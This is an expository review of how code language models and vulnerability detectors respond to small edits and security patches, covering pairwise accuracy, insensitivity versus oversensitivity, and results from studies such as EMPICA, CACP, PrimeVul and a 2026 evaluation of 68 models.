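Each name also stands for the share of pairs with that outcome, so the four add up to 1 if the detector always gives a verdict. P-C is the pairwise accuracy. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, write it as

pairwise accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷᵢ(vulnerable) = 1 and ŷᵢ(patched) = 0)

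where N is the number of pairs, ŷ is the detector's verdict, with 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe", and the outer 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The share of pairs with no reaction, meaning the detector gives both versions the same verdict, is P-V + P-B. These pairs are all cases of insensitivity, because the correct verdicts differ. In a P-V pair, the detector correctly flags the vulnerable version but still flags the code after the patch. In a P-B pair, it correctly labels the patched version benign but would give the same label if someone removed the patch.

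The four outcomes are closely related to the usual measures for single functions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of vulnerable versions that the detector flags, which happens in P-C and P-V. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patched versions that it flags, which happens in P-V and P-R. Therefore

TPR − FPR = (P-C + P-V) − (P-V + P-R) = P-C − P-R.

Half of the functions in a set of pairs are vulnerable, so accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of patched versions cleared, which is 1 − FPR:

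accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

2 × accuracy − 1 = TPR − FPR = P-C − P-R.

Cichoń and Dmitruk call P-C − P-R the net score. The derivation shows that one can calculate it without knowing which functions form a pair. It measures how well a detector separates vulnerable functions from patched ones overall, but not how often the detector gives both functions in a pair the same label.

An invented detector, A, is tested on 100 pairs. It gets both versions right in 20 pairs, flags both in 50, clears both in 25 and reverses the verdicts in 5. It did not react in 75 pairs, because it gave both versions the same verdict. It flagged 70 of the 100 vulnerable versions and 55 of the 100 patched ones, so its net score is 70% − 55% = 15%. Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share it got right gives the same result, 20% − 5% = 15%. Its accuracy is (70 + 45) / 200 = 57.5%, and twice that minus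 100% is also 15%.

A second detector, B, also flags 70 vulnerable versions and 55 patched ones, but not in the same pairs as A. It gets 40 pairs right, flags both versions in 30, clears both in 5, and flags only the patched version in 25. B has the same accuracy and net score as A, although it fails to react in only 35 pairs. Only the counts of the four outcomes show that A mostly gives both versions the same verdict, while B often changes its verdict in the wrong direction.

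### What a detector can score by chance

Many papers report an F1 score for vulnerability detectors, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where recall is the TPR. A detector that flags every function has a recall of 100% and, since half of the functions are vulnerable, a precision of 50%. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Its pairwise accuracy is zero, because it never labels a patched version as safe.

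Pairwise accuracy exposes this detector, but guessing can inflate that accuracy. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function independently with probability p. It flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one with probability p(1 − p), and does the reverse with the same probability. This product is largest when p is one half, so guessing can achieve an expected pairwise accuracy of up to 25%. The detector's expected net score is zero for every p.

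The table compares A and B with a detector that flags every function and with the expected results of one that guesses. The guessing detector flags 62.5% of functions, the same overall rate as A and B.

| Detector | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | No reaction | P-C − P-R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 75% | 15% | 0.62 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 5% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 0.62 |
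| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Guesses | 23.4% | 39.1% | 14.1% | 23.4% | 53.1% | 0% | 0.56 |

The detector that flags everything has the best F1 score, and the guesser has a higher pairwise accuracy than A, although neither uses the code. A gets pairs right four times as often as it reverses them. If a paper reported only F1 or only pairwise accuracy, A would rank below one of these two detectors.

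A model can score well by guessing even if the test counts only pairs where it was right about the original. In Li and Shin's test, a model that rejected 85% of all programs at random would wrongly reject most of the originals, and those pairs would be excluded. It would also reject 85% of the mutants made from the remaining originals, giving it a score of 85%.

In one result, adding a worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score from 33% to 85%. The example was a program that did not match its description, so it may have taught the model what to look for or made it more likely to answer "no" to anything. Comparing the share of original programs that the model accepted with and without the example would help distinguish these explanations.

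### Separating no reaction from a wrong one

Pairwise accuracy can be low because a model doesn't react to edits or because it reacts in the wrong direction, and the four outcomes separate these causes. Model A fails on 80 pairs, with no reaction on 75 and a reversed reaction on 5. Model B fails on 60, with no reaction on 35 and a reversed reaction on 25. Model A would benefit most from training that makes it more sensitive to small edits. Model B already changes its verdict often and needs to get better at identifying what an edit does.

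Tasks with many possible answers need a slightly different count. Suppose a model correctly predicts the output of 100 functions, and a researcher then makes a mutant of each that returns something else. The model repeats the old output for 30 mutants, gives the correct new output for 50 and gives a different wrong output for 20. Its insensitivity rate is 30%, and its accuracy on the mutants is 50%. If we counted only whether the answer changed, the model would score 70%, because the 20 wrong reactions would count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues' sensitivity score, which averages how different the two answers are, has this weakness.

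### Reactions that are only noise

A changed answer does not show that the model noticed the edit, because the answer might have changed anyway. Li and Shin found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by default gave different answers to the same prompt. The guessing detector in the table would change its verdict in 47% of pairs, even if both versions were identical. By that measure alone, it would seem more sensitive than A, which changes its verdict in 25%.

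As a control, researchers can ask about the same program more than once and count how often the answer changes. To reduce this noise, Li and Shin lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and Cichoń and Dmitruk asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict.

A model that answers identical prompts consistently can still be oversensitive to edits that preserve a program's behaviour. All the networks that Rabin and colleagues tested were susceptible to such edits, to a degree that varied with the network and the dataset. Researchers therefore also have to compare the reaction rate after behaviour-changing edits with the rate after behaviour-preserving ones.

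Nguyen and colleagues' results for method names show the difference this makes. They set the temperature to zero and averaged the results over four models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama.

| Language | Names changed after behaviour-changing edits | Names changed after behaviour-preserving edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
| Python | 59% | 52% | 7 points |

The models changed 59% of the names when an edit changed what a Python program did, but they also changed 52% when the program still did the same thing. Most of the reactions therefore probably had little to do with behaviour, so the 59% alone is not a good measure of how often the models detected a change in behaviour.

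The comparison is less reliable when the two kinds of edit also differ in other ways, such as size. Nguyen and colleagues' behaviour-preserving edits included renaming variables and turning for-loops into while-loops, which can alter many more characters than a behaviour-changing edit such as replacing a plus sign. A model that responds to the amount of changed text would react more to the behaviour-preserving edit, so the difference between its two reactions would understate its sensitivity to behaviour.

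Equivalent mutants could make a better control. In is_prime, changing == to != breaks the function, but changing the same == to <= doesn't affect its behavior. If a model changes its answer equally often after both edits, its reactions aren't evidence that it can tell which edit changes what the function does.

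## Summaries, method names, predicted outputs and completions

The figures for method names come from EMPICA, a testing framework that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024. It appears to be the first systematic test of code models for both oversensitivity and insensitivity. It also covers summaries and predicted outputs, so readers can compare the three tasks. The models it tested are now old, and later studies are a better guide to how recent ones behave.

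### Both faults in one test

Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and MagicCoder. The researchers made four kinds of behaviour-preserving edit and four kinds of behaviour-changing edit to each model's own Java and Python solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval, a public programming benchmark. If oᵢ is the model's answer for program i and oᵢ′ is its answer for the edited version, the two scores are

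robustness = (1/n) Σ sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′) for behaviour-preserving edits

sensitivity = (1/n) Σ [1 − sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′)] for behaviour-changing edits

where n is the number of programs and sim is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. For predicted outputs, sim is 1 if the predictions are equal and 0 otherwise. Method names can be scored in the same way, or by the overlap between the words in them. For summaries, Nguyen and colleagues turned each text into an embedding and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

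An ideal model would score close to 1 on both measures. For a model that never changes its answer, or always does, the two scores add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from the sum therefore shows how much more similar the answers are after behaviour-preserving edits than after behaviour-changing ones. These are the averages over the four models and both languages, with method names scored as equal or different:

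| Task | Robustness | Sensitivity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Method names | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Predicted outputs | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The summaries stayed just as similar whether or not an edit changed what the program did. The models changed their method names and predicted outputs far more often, but after both kinds of edit. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models are more robust than sensitive. The models barely distinguished the two kinds of edit in any task (last column), which is a more basic problem.

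The results for single edits make this clearer. The table shows how much DeepSeek-Coder's answers for Java programs changed on average.

| Edit | Preserves behaviour? | Summaries | Method names | Predicted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a for-loop into a while-loop | Yes | 0.05 | 28% | 22% |
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | Yes | 0.06 | 20% | 32% |
| Rename variables | Yes | 0.12 | 66% | 38% |
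| Reorder parameters | Yes | 0.07 | 28% | – |
| Negate a condition | No | 0.06 | 55% | 38% |
| Remove a condition | No | 0.12 | 61% | 52% |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | No | 0.08 | 51% | 51% |
| Remove a definition | No | 0.09 | 49% | 50% |

Renaming variables changed the summaries twice as much as negating a condition did, and it also changed more of the method names. Each edit changed 38% of the predicted outputs, although renaming variables does not affect what a function returns. In Python, renaming changed 49% and negating a condition changed 50%. Removing a condition had the largest effect of the behaviour-changing edits, perhaps because it alters more of the text.

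Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models did no better. Versions of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters all had a robustness of about 0.92 and a sensitivity of about 0.09 for summaries. The researchers also asked the four models directly which statements in a program depend on which others. GPT-3.5 found 54% of the pairs in Python where one statement decides whether the other runs, but only 1% of the pairs where one statement uses a value that the other set.

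### What the similarity of two summaries can hide

One example in EMPICA is a Java function called isPrime that Code Llama had written. Nguyen and colleagues negated both of its conditions, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards and true for every number below 2. Code Llama still wrote that the function checks whether a number is prime, and it described each condition as it had been before the edit.

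That summary is plainly wrong, but the average sensitivity of 0.10 does not show how many of the others were. Embeddings represent a sentence's topic better than they represent negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared sentences from a standard collection with their negations and found that the similarity was always between 0.6 and 1. Two of the embedding models came from Sentence-Transformers, a software library built around Sentence-BERT, which Nguyen and colleagues give as their example of an encoder for summaries. For about half of the sentence pairs that people had rated as roughly equivalent, the embeddings placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in the pair. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating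 one of them raised it to 0.98.

A model could therefore describe every edit correctly and still have a low sensitivity score. Comparing with behaviour-preserving edits does not fully solve this, because ordinary rewording can lower the similarity of two summaries as much as a real correction does. Nguyen and colleagues also measured similarity by the words the summaries share, weighted by rarity. The average difference between the two kinds of edit was still only 0.01, but a single "not" counts for little in that measure too.

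The function's name is another complication. The edited function was still called isPrime, so a programmer might also say it is meant to check for primes. That could justify the first sentence of Code Llama's summary, but not its description of the conditions. Nguyen and colleagues had to blank out the name for the method-name task, which may be one reason the models reacted more strongly there.

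### Summaries that people compared

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain a program in plain English, edited the program to change its behaviour, and asked again in a new session. A human reader then compared the two summaries and judged whether they revealed the edit, so a difference in wording alone did not count.

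The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had written with some manual editing. The researchers made 27 edits to each, 324 in total, and had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise the edited programs. Two of the researchers independently judged every pair of summaries and agreed on 96.6%. GPT-4's summaries revealed 76.5% of the edits to single functions, 33.3% of those to programs with one class, 28.4% with several classes, and 17.3% with several classes running in parallel threads. Neither the type of edit nor its position in the program made a significant difference.

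Programs whose summaries revealed the edit also tended to be shorter, with a median length of 60 lines, compared with 116 for the others. Complex programs tend to be longer, so it is hard to say whether length or complexity was responsible. A summary of a longer program also has less room for any one line.

For the second experiment, Khatib and colleagues took 50 human-written programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a benchmark of mostly single functions. They made three edits to each program and compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which came out two years later.

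| Edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, repeat or move a statement | 46% | 76% |
| Change an operator | 44% | 88% |
| Change a value | 58% | 92% |
| All edits | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Some of GPT-4's failed summaries were wrong in the same way as Code Llama's. When an edit made a method return the last element of a heap instead of the first, GPT-4 still wrote that the method returns the smallest element. When a program multiplied its size by its capacity, GPT-4 wrote that it divides them, as programs of that kind normally do. Another edited program printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 wrote that it prints their wallet balances.

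Other summaries failed because they left out the detail that had changed. Such a summary may be accurate for both versions, in which case the model has made no mistake. The 14.7% of edits that GPT-5.2 missed is therefore an upper limit on how often insensitivity made its summaries wrong.

GPT-5.2's summaries often described both what the code was meant to do and what it did. More than 48% of the summaries that revealed the edit also described the code as faulty, with words such as "bug" or "will crash". Such summaries are probably the most useful to a programmer. But the functions were short, and a single researcher judged the summaries. Khatib and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, where GPT-4 had done worst. They tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on a few of those programs and saw the same kinds of failure.

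GPT-4 seems to have been better at noticing edits when the question drew attention to them. Li and Shin asked models whether a function matched its description. An earlier version of GPT-4 rejected about 85% of the mutants, and GPT-3.5 about 34%. GPT-4's scores ranged from 78% in Java to 89% in Python. GPT-3.5 tended to fail on functions longer than 183 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). The two studies used different programs, and a model quick to answer "no" has an advantage in the matching test. Even so, the gap between 85% and 49% suggests that a model's summary may omit a discrepancy that the model would have reported if asked.

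### Predicted outputs

After behaviour-changing edits, the models in EMPICA repeated their earlier prediction in 53% of cases. Some of these repeated predictions must have been correct, like the prediction for 8 after the negation of is_prime, so even a model that predicted every output correctly would have a sensitivity below 1.

Recent models predict outputs much more accurately than earlier ones. Spiess and colleagues took 684 of the short Python functions in CRUXEval and generated ten new inputs for each. The new inputs show whether a model can work out an output or only gets the published example right. They don't test insensitivity to edits, because the code stayed the same.

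| Model | Original input | New inputs | Functions with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33% |

GPT-5.2's mistakes were concentrated in certain functions. It got every output right for 56% of the functions, but would have done so for only about 10% if its mistakes had been spread evenly. Behaviour-preserving edits to the code lowered its accuracy about as much as new inputs did.

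Behaviour-changing edits often make a program crash, and crashes are harder for models to predict. Spiess and colleagues tested models on inputs that raise an exception, and GPT-5 Nano predicted the right exception in 72% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5.2 in 15%. They suspect that this was partly because the prompt asked for a return value, which may have led the models to invent one. This explanation fits the study by Khatib and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 wrote summaries that could mention a crash and often did.

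A model can also learn to predict the effect of edits to one particular program. Plein (2026), in *Neural Change Prediction*, made many mutants of a program, ran them on a set of test inputs, and trained GPT-4.1 on the changes in the output. The trained model predicted the effect of a single new mutation with 95% accuracy. However, the method requires running many mutants of the same program first, so the result provides little evidence about code that is new to the model.

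### Completing an edited function

A completion has to fit the code already written. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) used this requirement to build a test called Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates (CACP). A counterfactual here is a version of the input that differs in one chosen respect.

The main example is a function that finds the largest sum along any path from the top to the bottom of a triangle of numbers. At each position, the function compares the two numbers below and adds the larger one.

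```python
if tri[i+1][j] > tri[i+1][j+1]:
    tri[i][j] += tri[i+1][j]
else:
    tri[i][j] += tri[i+1][j+1]
```

Hooda and colleagues took a function that returns the largest sum, changed > to <= in its condition and swapped the two branches, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. They then cut off both versions after the line with the condition and had a model write the rest. The edited version needs a different completion because its branches must come in the opposite order. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, completed the original correctly but wrote the same lines for the edited version. The resulting function adds the smaller number each time and returns the smallest sum.

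The edit therefore preserves the behaviour of the whole program but changes the correct completion. A correct completion always exists and is no harder to write than the original, since it consists of the same two branches in the opposite order.

To score a model, Hooda and colleagues ran unit tests on the completed programs. Let A be 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it does not. For a description h, a partial program x, its edited version x′ and a model M, the mutation effect is

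ME = |A(h, x′, M(h, x′)) − A(h, x, M(h, x))|

which is 1 if the model succeeds on only one of the two versions. The average mutation effect is the mean of ME over all pairs, leaving out those where the model fails on both versions. A lower value is better.

The researchers tested ten models, all from 2023 or earlier: StarCoder and several sizes of Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2. The table gives the lowest and highest average mutation effect among them. HumanEval and MBPP contain fairly simple problems, while CodeContests problems come from programming competitions.

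| Edit | HumanEval and MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Give variables random names | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Shuffle the names among the variables | 15–29% | 16–25% |
| Rename a variable from its second assignment on | 5–22% | 18–34% |
| Swap two independent statements | 5–13% | 5–13% |

Swapping two independent statements had the smallest effect, and it is the only one of these edits that always leaves the old completion correct. After a variable is renamed, a completion that uses the old name will fail or read the wrong value. So the models did worst where the completion needed to change. However, random names are also less informative, which could cause mistakes even in a model that detected every change. The 5–22% in the fourth row is based on only 22 pairs of programs.

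The average mutation effect counts every failure after an edit, including those where the model wrote something new that was wrong. Because it uses an absolute value, it also counts cases where a model succeeded only on the edited version. It therefore does not measure how often models were insensitive to edits. Finding how often they behaved like StarCoder in the example would require comparing the completions themselves.

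Larger models were generally less affected, but not when the branches were swapped in the harder problems, where the effect was 27% for the smallest version of Code Llama and 32% for the largest. Hooda and colleagues also found that the direction of the change mattered. In StarCoder's training data, > was 3.8 times as common as <=. Replacing > with <= lowered the share of correct completions by 17 percentage points, but the opposite replacement lowered it by only 1.5 points.

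### Completing code that already contains a mistake

Programmers also ask for completions when the code they have written so far is wrong. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, call this "a dual problem to adversarial examples". They define a potential bug as a small edit to the beginning of a program that makes a previously working completion fail, so repeating that completion is always an error.

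They built two collections. For buggy-HumanEval, they replaced one operator in a correct solution with its opposite, confirmed that the altered solution failed a test, and cut it off somewhere after the change. This gave them 1,896 partial programs from 107 problems. For buggy-FixEval, they used 292 pairs of programming contest submissions, each consisting of a wrong program and a later correct one by the same person. The model received the first half of either version. The table shows how often the first completion passed all tests.

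| Model and collection | Correct beginning | Beginning with a bug | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B, buggy-HumanEval | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| CodeGen 16B, buggy-HumanEval | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| CodeGen 2B, buggy-FixEval | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| CodeGen 16B, buggy-FixEval | 49.4% | 8.0% | 17.6% |

The models did worse with a faulty beginning than with almost no code. This alone doesn't show that they overlooked the bug, because a faulty beginning can be very hard to continue correctly. In one example, a function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the edit changed "balance < 0" to "balance >= 0". CodeGen continued the edited code differently, but the function was still wrong.

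Dinh and colleagues found that in 90% of the instances they examined from buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen's most common completion was the same whether or not the beginning contained the bug. When they took the 2B model's completions for buggy beginnings and attached them to the correct beginnings, the share that passed rose from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for completions written for the correct beginnings. In most of the failures with buggy beginnings, the model had evidently continued the program as if the bug were not there.

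For the real mistakes in buggy-FixEval, the same exchange raised the share only from 4.3% to 4.6%. Dinh and colleagues treat the whole experiment as evidence that the models fail to react, but this half of it is evidence against that. If CodeGen had ignored the contestants' mistakes, its completions should have worked with the corrected code. Perhaps the faulty code led it to write a different kind of solution, or the two versions differed in other ways that made the completions incompatible. Either way, the clear result for single swapped operators does not carry over to mistakes people made.

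Misleading code has also been a problem for newer, much stronger models than CodeGen. In a test from *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), models had to adapt existing code to a new context in which parts of it were wrong. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of the tasks, compared with 69% when it completed the code from scratch, and DeepSeek-V3 in 53% compared with 71%.

### Finding the line that changed

The model was not told that anything was wrong in any of these tasks, but in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) told it that the program had a fault. They inserted one fault into a Java or Python program of at least 50 lines, described what the program should do, and asked the model for the number of the faulty line. The faults were simple, such as a swapped operator, a loop that runs once too often or a return statement in the wrong place.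 The researchers kept only the faults that at least one of their ten models had found, to exclude any that could not be recognised from the description.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the ten, found 33% of the swapped arithmetic operators in Python and 32% in Java. It found 45% of the loops with the wrong limit in Python and 83% in Java. GPT-4o found between 17% and 33% of faults, depending on the type. A model that identified the faulty statement but miscounted the lines got no credit, so these figures may understate how many faults the models detected.

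Haroon and colleagues then took the faults that a model had found and made behaviour-preserving edits around them, such as adding misleading comments, renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. In 78% of cases, the model no longer found the fault. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a loop that stopped one row too early in a program that places queens on a chessboard. After the researchers renamed the main function and a variable and added a misleading comment, the model flagged a harmless line instead.

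Oversensitivity and insensitivity are hard to separate in this task, because a model confused by a harmless edit also overlooks a line that breaks the program. A fault's position also strongly affected whether the models found it. Of the faults they found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% were in the last.

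## Vulnerability detectors that give one verdict before and after a fix

Security patches are a good test of whether a code model notices a change in behaviour. A patch often alters only a line or two, so the versions before and after it look nearly identical, but the correct verdict changes from "vulnerable" to "safe". Unlike a mutant, the vulnerable version contains a mistake that a programmer really made. The verdict is also a single word, so nobody has to judge whether two summaries mean the same thing.

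Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, use an example from GPAC, an open-source package for handling video and audio. One of its functions reads a number called pps_id from a video stream and uses it as an index into an array. In the patched version, the function stops and returns −1 if this condition is true:

```c
(pps_id<0) || (pps_id > 255)
```

The old version of the line let negative numbers through. In C, a negative index points to memory before the array, so a specially made video file could make the program read or overwrite unrelated data. The comparison with zero removes the flaw. Everything else that might suggest a verdict, such as the video parsing, the variable names and the array, is the same in both versions.

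### Six detectors tested for both faults

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) used behaviour-preserving edits to test detectors for oversensitivity and security patches to test the same detectors for insensitivity.

The six detectors were small code models such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and five came from the public leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models. The main dataset, Devign, contains about 26,400 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. It includes vulnerable functions as they were before a security fix, but not after. Risse and Böhme used the recorded commit numbers to retrieve the fixed versions from the two projects, and called the resulting set of about 13,100 pairs VulnPatchPairs.

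Their first algorithm measures oversensitivity and checks whether training can remove it. They trained a detector on ordinary code, then applied one edit to every function in the test set and measured how much the score fell. Next, they also applied that edit to the training set, retrained the detector and tested it again. Finally, they tested the retrained detector on functions with a different edit. They repeated this for 11 edits, including renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs and adding comments. The table shows the average change in score, compared with a detector trained and tested on unedited code. VulDeePecker is a second collection of C and C++ code.

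| Where the researchers made edits | Accuracy on Devign | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Test set only | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Training and test sets, same edit | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Training and test sets, different edits | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on edited functions taught the detectors to handle one particular edit but made them slightly worse at handling the others. Training on a random mixture of edits helped somewhat with an edit that was not in the mixture. Renaming lowered accuracy by about one point or less, while adding an extra function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector.

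The second algorithm measures how well detectors distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. It trains each detector once on Devign and once on VulnPatchPairs, then tests both resulting models on both datasets. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Detector | Trained on Devign, tested on Devign | Trained on Devign, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on Devign |
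|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

When patched functions replaced the ordinary safe ones in the test, average accuracy fell by 22 points, about nine times the loss from behaviour-preserving edits. The detectors would have seemed fairly reliable if tested only with behaviour-preserving edits. Training on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions helped, but detectors trained this way did about ten points worse on ordinary functions than detectors trained on Devign.

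Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors cannot distinguish vulnerable functions from their patches. CodeBERT did react to many of the patches, but in the wrong direction. Its accuracy was 29.4%, while a detector that gave both functions in every pair the same verdict would have an accuracy of exactly 50%. The share of pairs in which it got both functions right, minus the share in which it got both wrong, was therefore about −41%. This means that in at least 41% of pairs, it must have cleared the vulnerable version and flagged the patched one.

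The study does not explain this reversal. One possible cause is that patches tend to add code. A detector that had learned to associate longer functions with vulnerabilities would then tend to label the patched function vulnerable and the original safe.

Mislabelled functions are an unlikely cause. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and confirmed 68, while a stricter check by Ding and colleagues confirmed only 36% of a sample from VulnPatchPairs. But if both versions of a function are safe, a detector that gives them the same verdict is scored right on one and wrong on the other, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%. Such pairs could explain the scores of CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart, but not a score of 29%.

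### PrimeVul and the models of 2024

Ding and colleagues published the PrimeVul dataset in 2024 to repeat such tests with better data. They merged four earlier collections and left out Devign, because many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They labelled a function as vulnerable if it was the only one a security fix changed, or if the public record of a flaw pointed to it. This gave them 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects.

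Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates, including functions that differed only in spacing. In one of the earlier collections, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test set also appeared in the training set, so a model could do well on that test by remembering them. To make their own test more like real use, they sorted the commits by date, trained models on the oldest 80% and tested them on the newest 10%.

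These changes alone lowered scores sharply. StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul, an older collection. The same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead raised this only to 18%.

For the paired test, the researchers matched vulnerable functions with their patched versions and kept the pairs whose two versions shared at least 80% of their text. The test set contained 564 such pairs. "Fine-tuned" in the table means the researchers trained an existing model further on labelled functions.

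| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B, fine-tuned | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| CodeGen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.2% | 5.3% | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4, shown two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
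| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

The fine-tuned models gave both versions the same verdict in at least 95% of pairs, and that verdict was usually "safe". PrimeVul contains about 32 safe functions for every vulnerable one, so Ding and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to favour the common answer. They retrained UniXcoder with a penalty up to 40 times as large for errors on vulnerable functions. It then flagged both versions as vulnerable in 18–26% of pairs instead of 12%, but it still could not tell them apart. A training method that pushes apart the model's internal representations of safe and vulnerable functions raised the share of pairs with both verdicts correct only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

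Ding and colleagues describe GPT-4's result as no better than random guessing, because guessing gets more pairs right. This is a little harsh, since guessing would also reverse about as many pairs as it got right, whereas GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 12.9% right and reversed 8.3%. It had some ability to recognise a fix, but gave both versions the same verdict in 79% of pairs. All these models are now out of date, but the paired test is still in use.

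### Results up to September 2026

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published results for 68 newer models. They ran 61 open models themselves and accessed the other seven through their providers. The models judged one function at a time. The researchers tested the seven provider-run models on six collections of pairs, including PrimeVul and VulnPatchPairs, and each model got between 6% and 25% of pairs right on every collection. On PrimeVul, the seven scored between 7% and 18%, not far from GPT-4's 12.9% two years earlier.

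The table shows their results on the largest test, which had 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
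| Qwen3 Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 flagged both versions of most functions, which gave it the highest F1 score even though it got only 11% of pairs right. Across the 42 combinations, the F1 score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Its correlation with the share of correct pairs was only 0.16. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a score for single functions mostly measures how readily a model flags code.

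When the stronger models gave the two versions different verdicts, they were usually right. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in about 20% of pairs, and in nine out of ten of those it flagged the vulnerable version. Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model, got more pairs right, but it also flagged only the fixed version in almost six times as many pairs as Claude Opus 4.8 did. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.8's mistakes therefore came from giving both versions the same verdict, unlike CodeBERT's in 2023.

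For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. But for 64 of the 68, the two verdicts in a pair agreed more often than they would if the model judged each version independently, so the verdicts evidently depend on the code that the two versions share.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether the low scores came from the way they ran the tests. Using another language model instead of a simple program to read the verdict from each answer changed the typical score by only 0.1 points. Increasing GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens raised its score on 90 pairs from 6.7% to 8.9%, a difference that could be chance. They used only one prompt, so they could not say how much its wording affected the scores.

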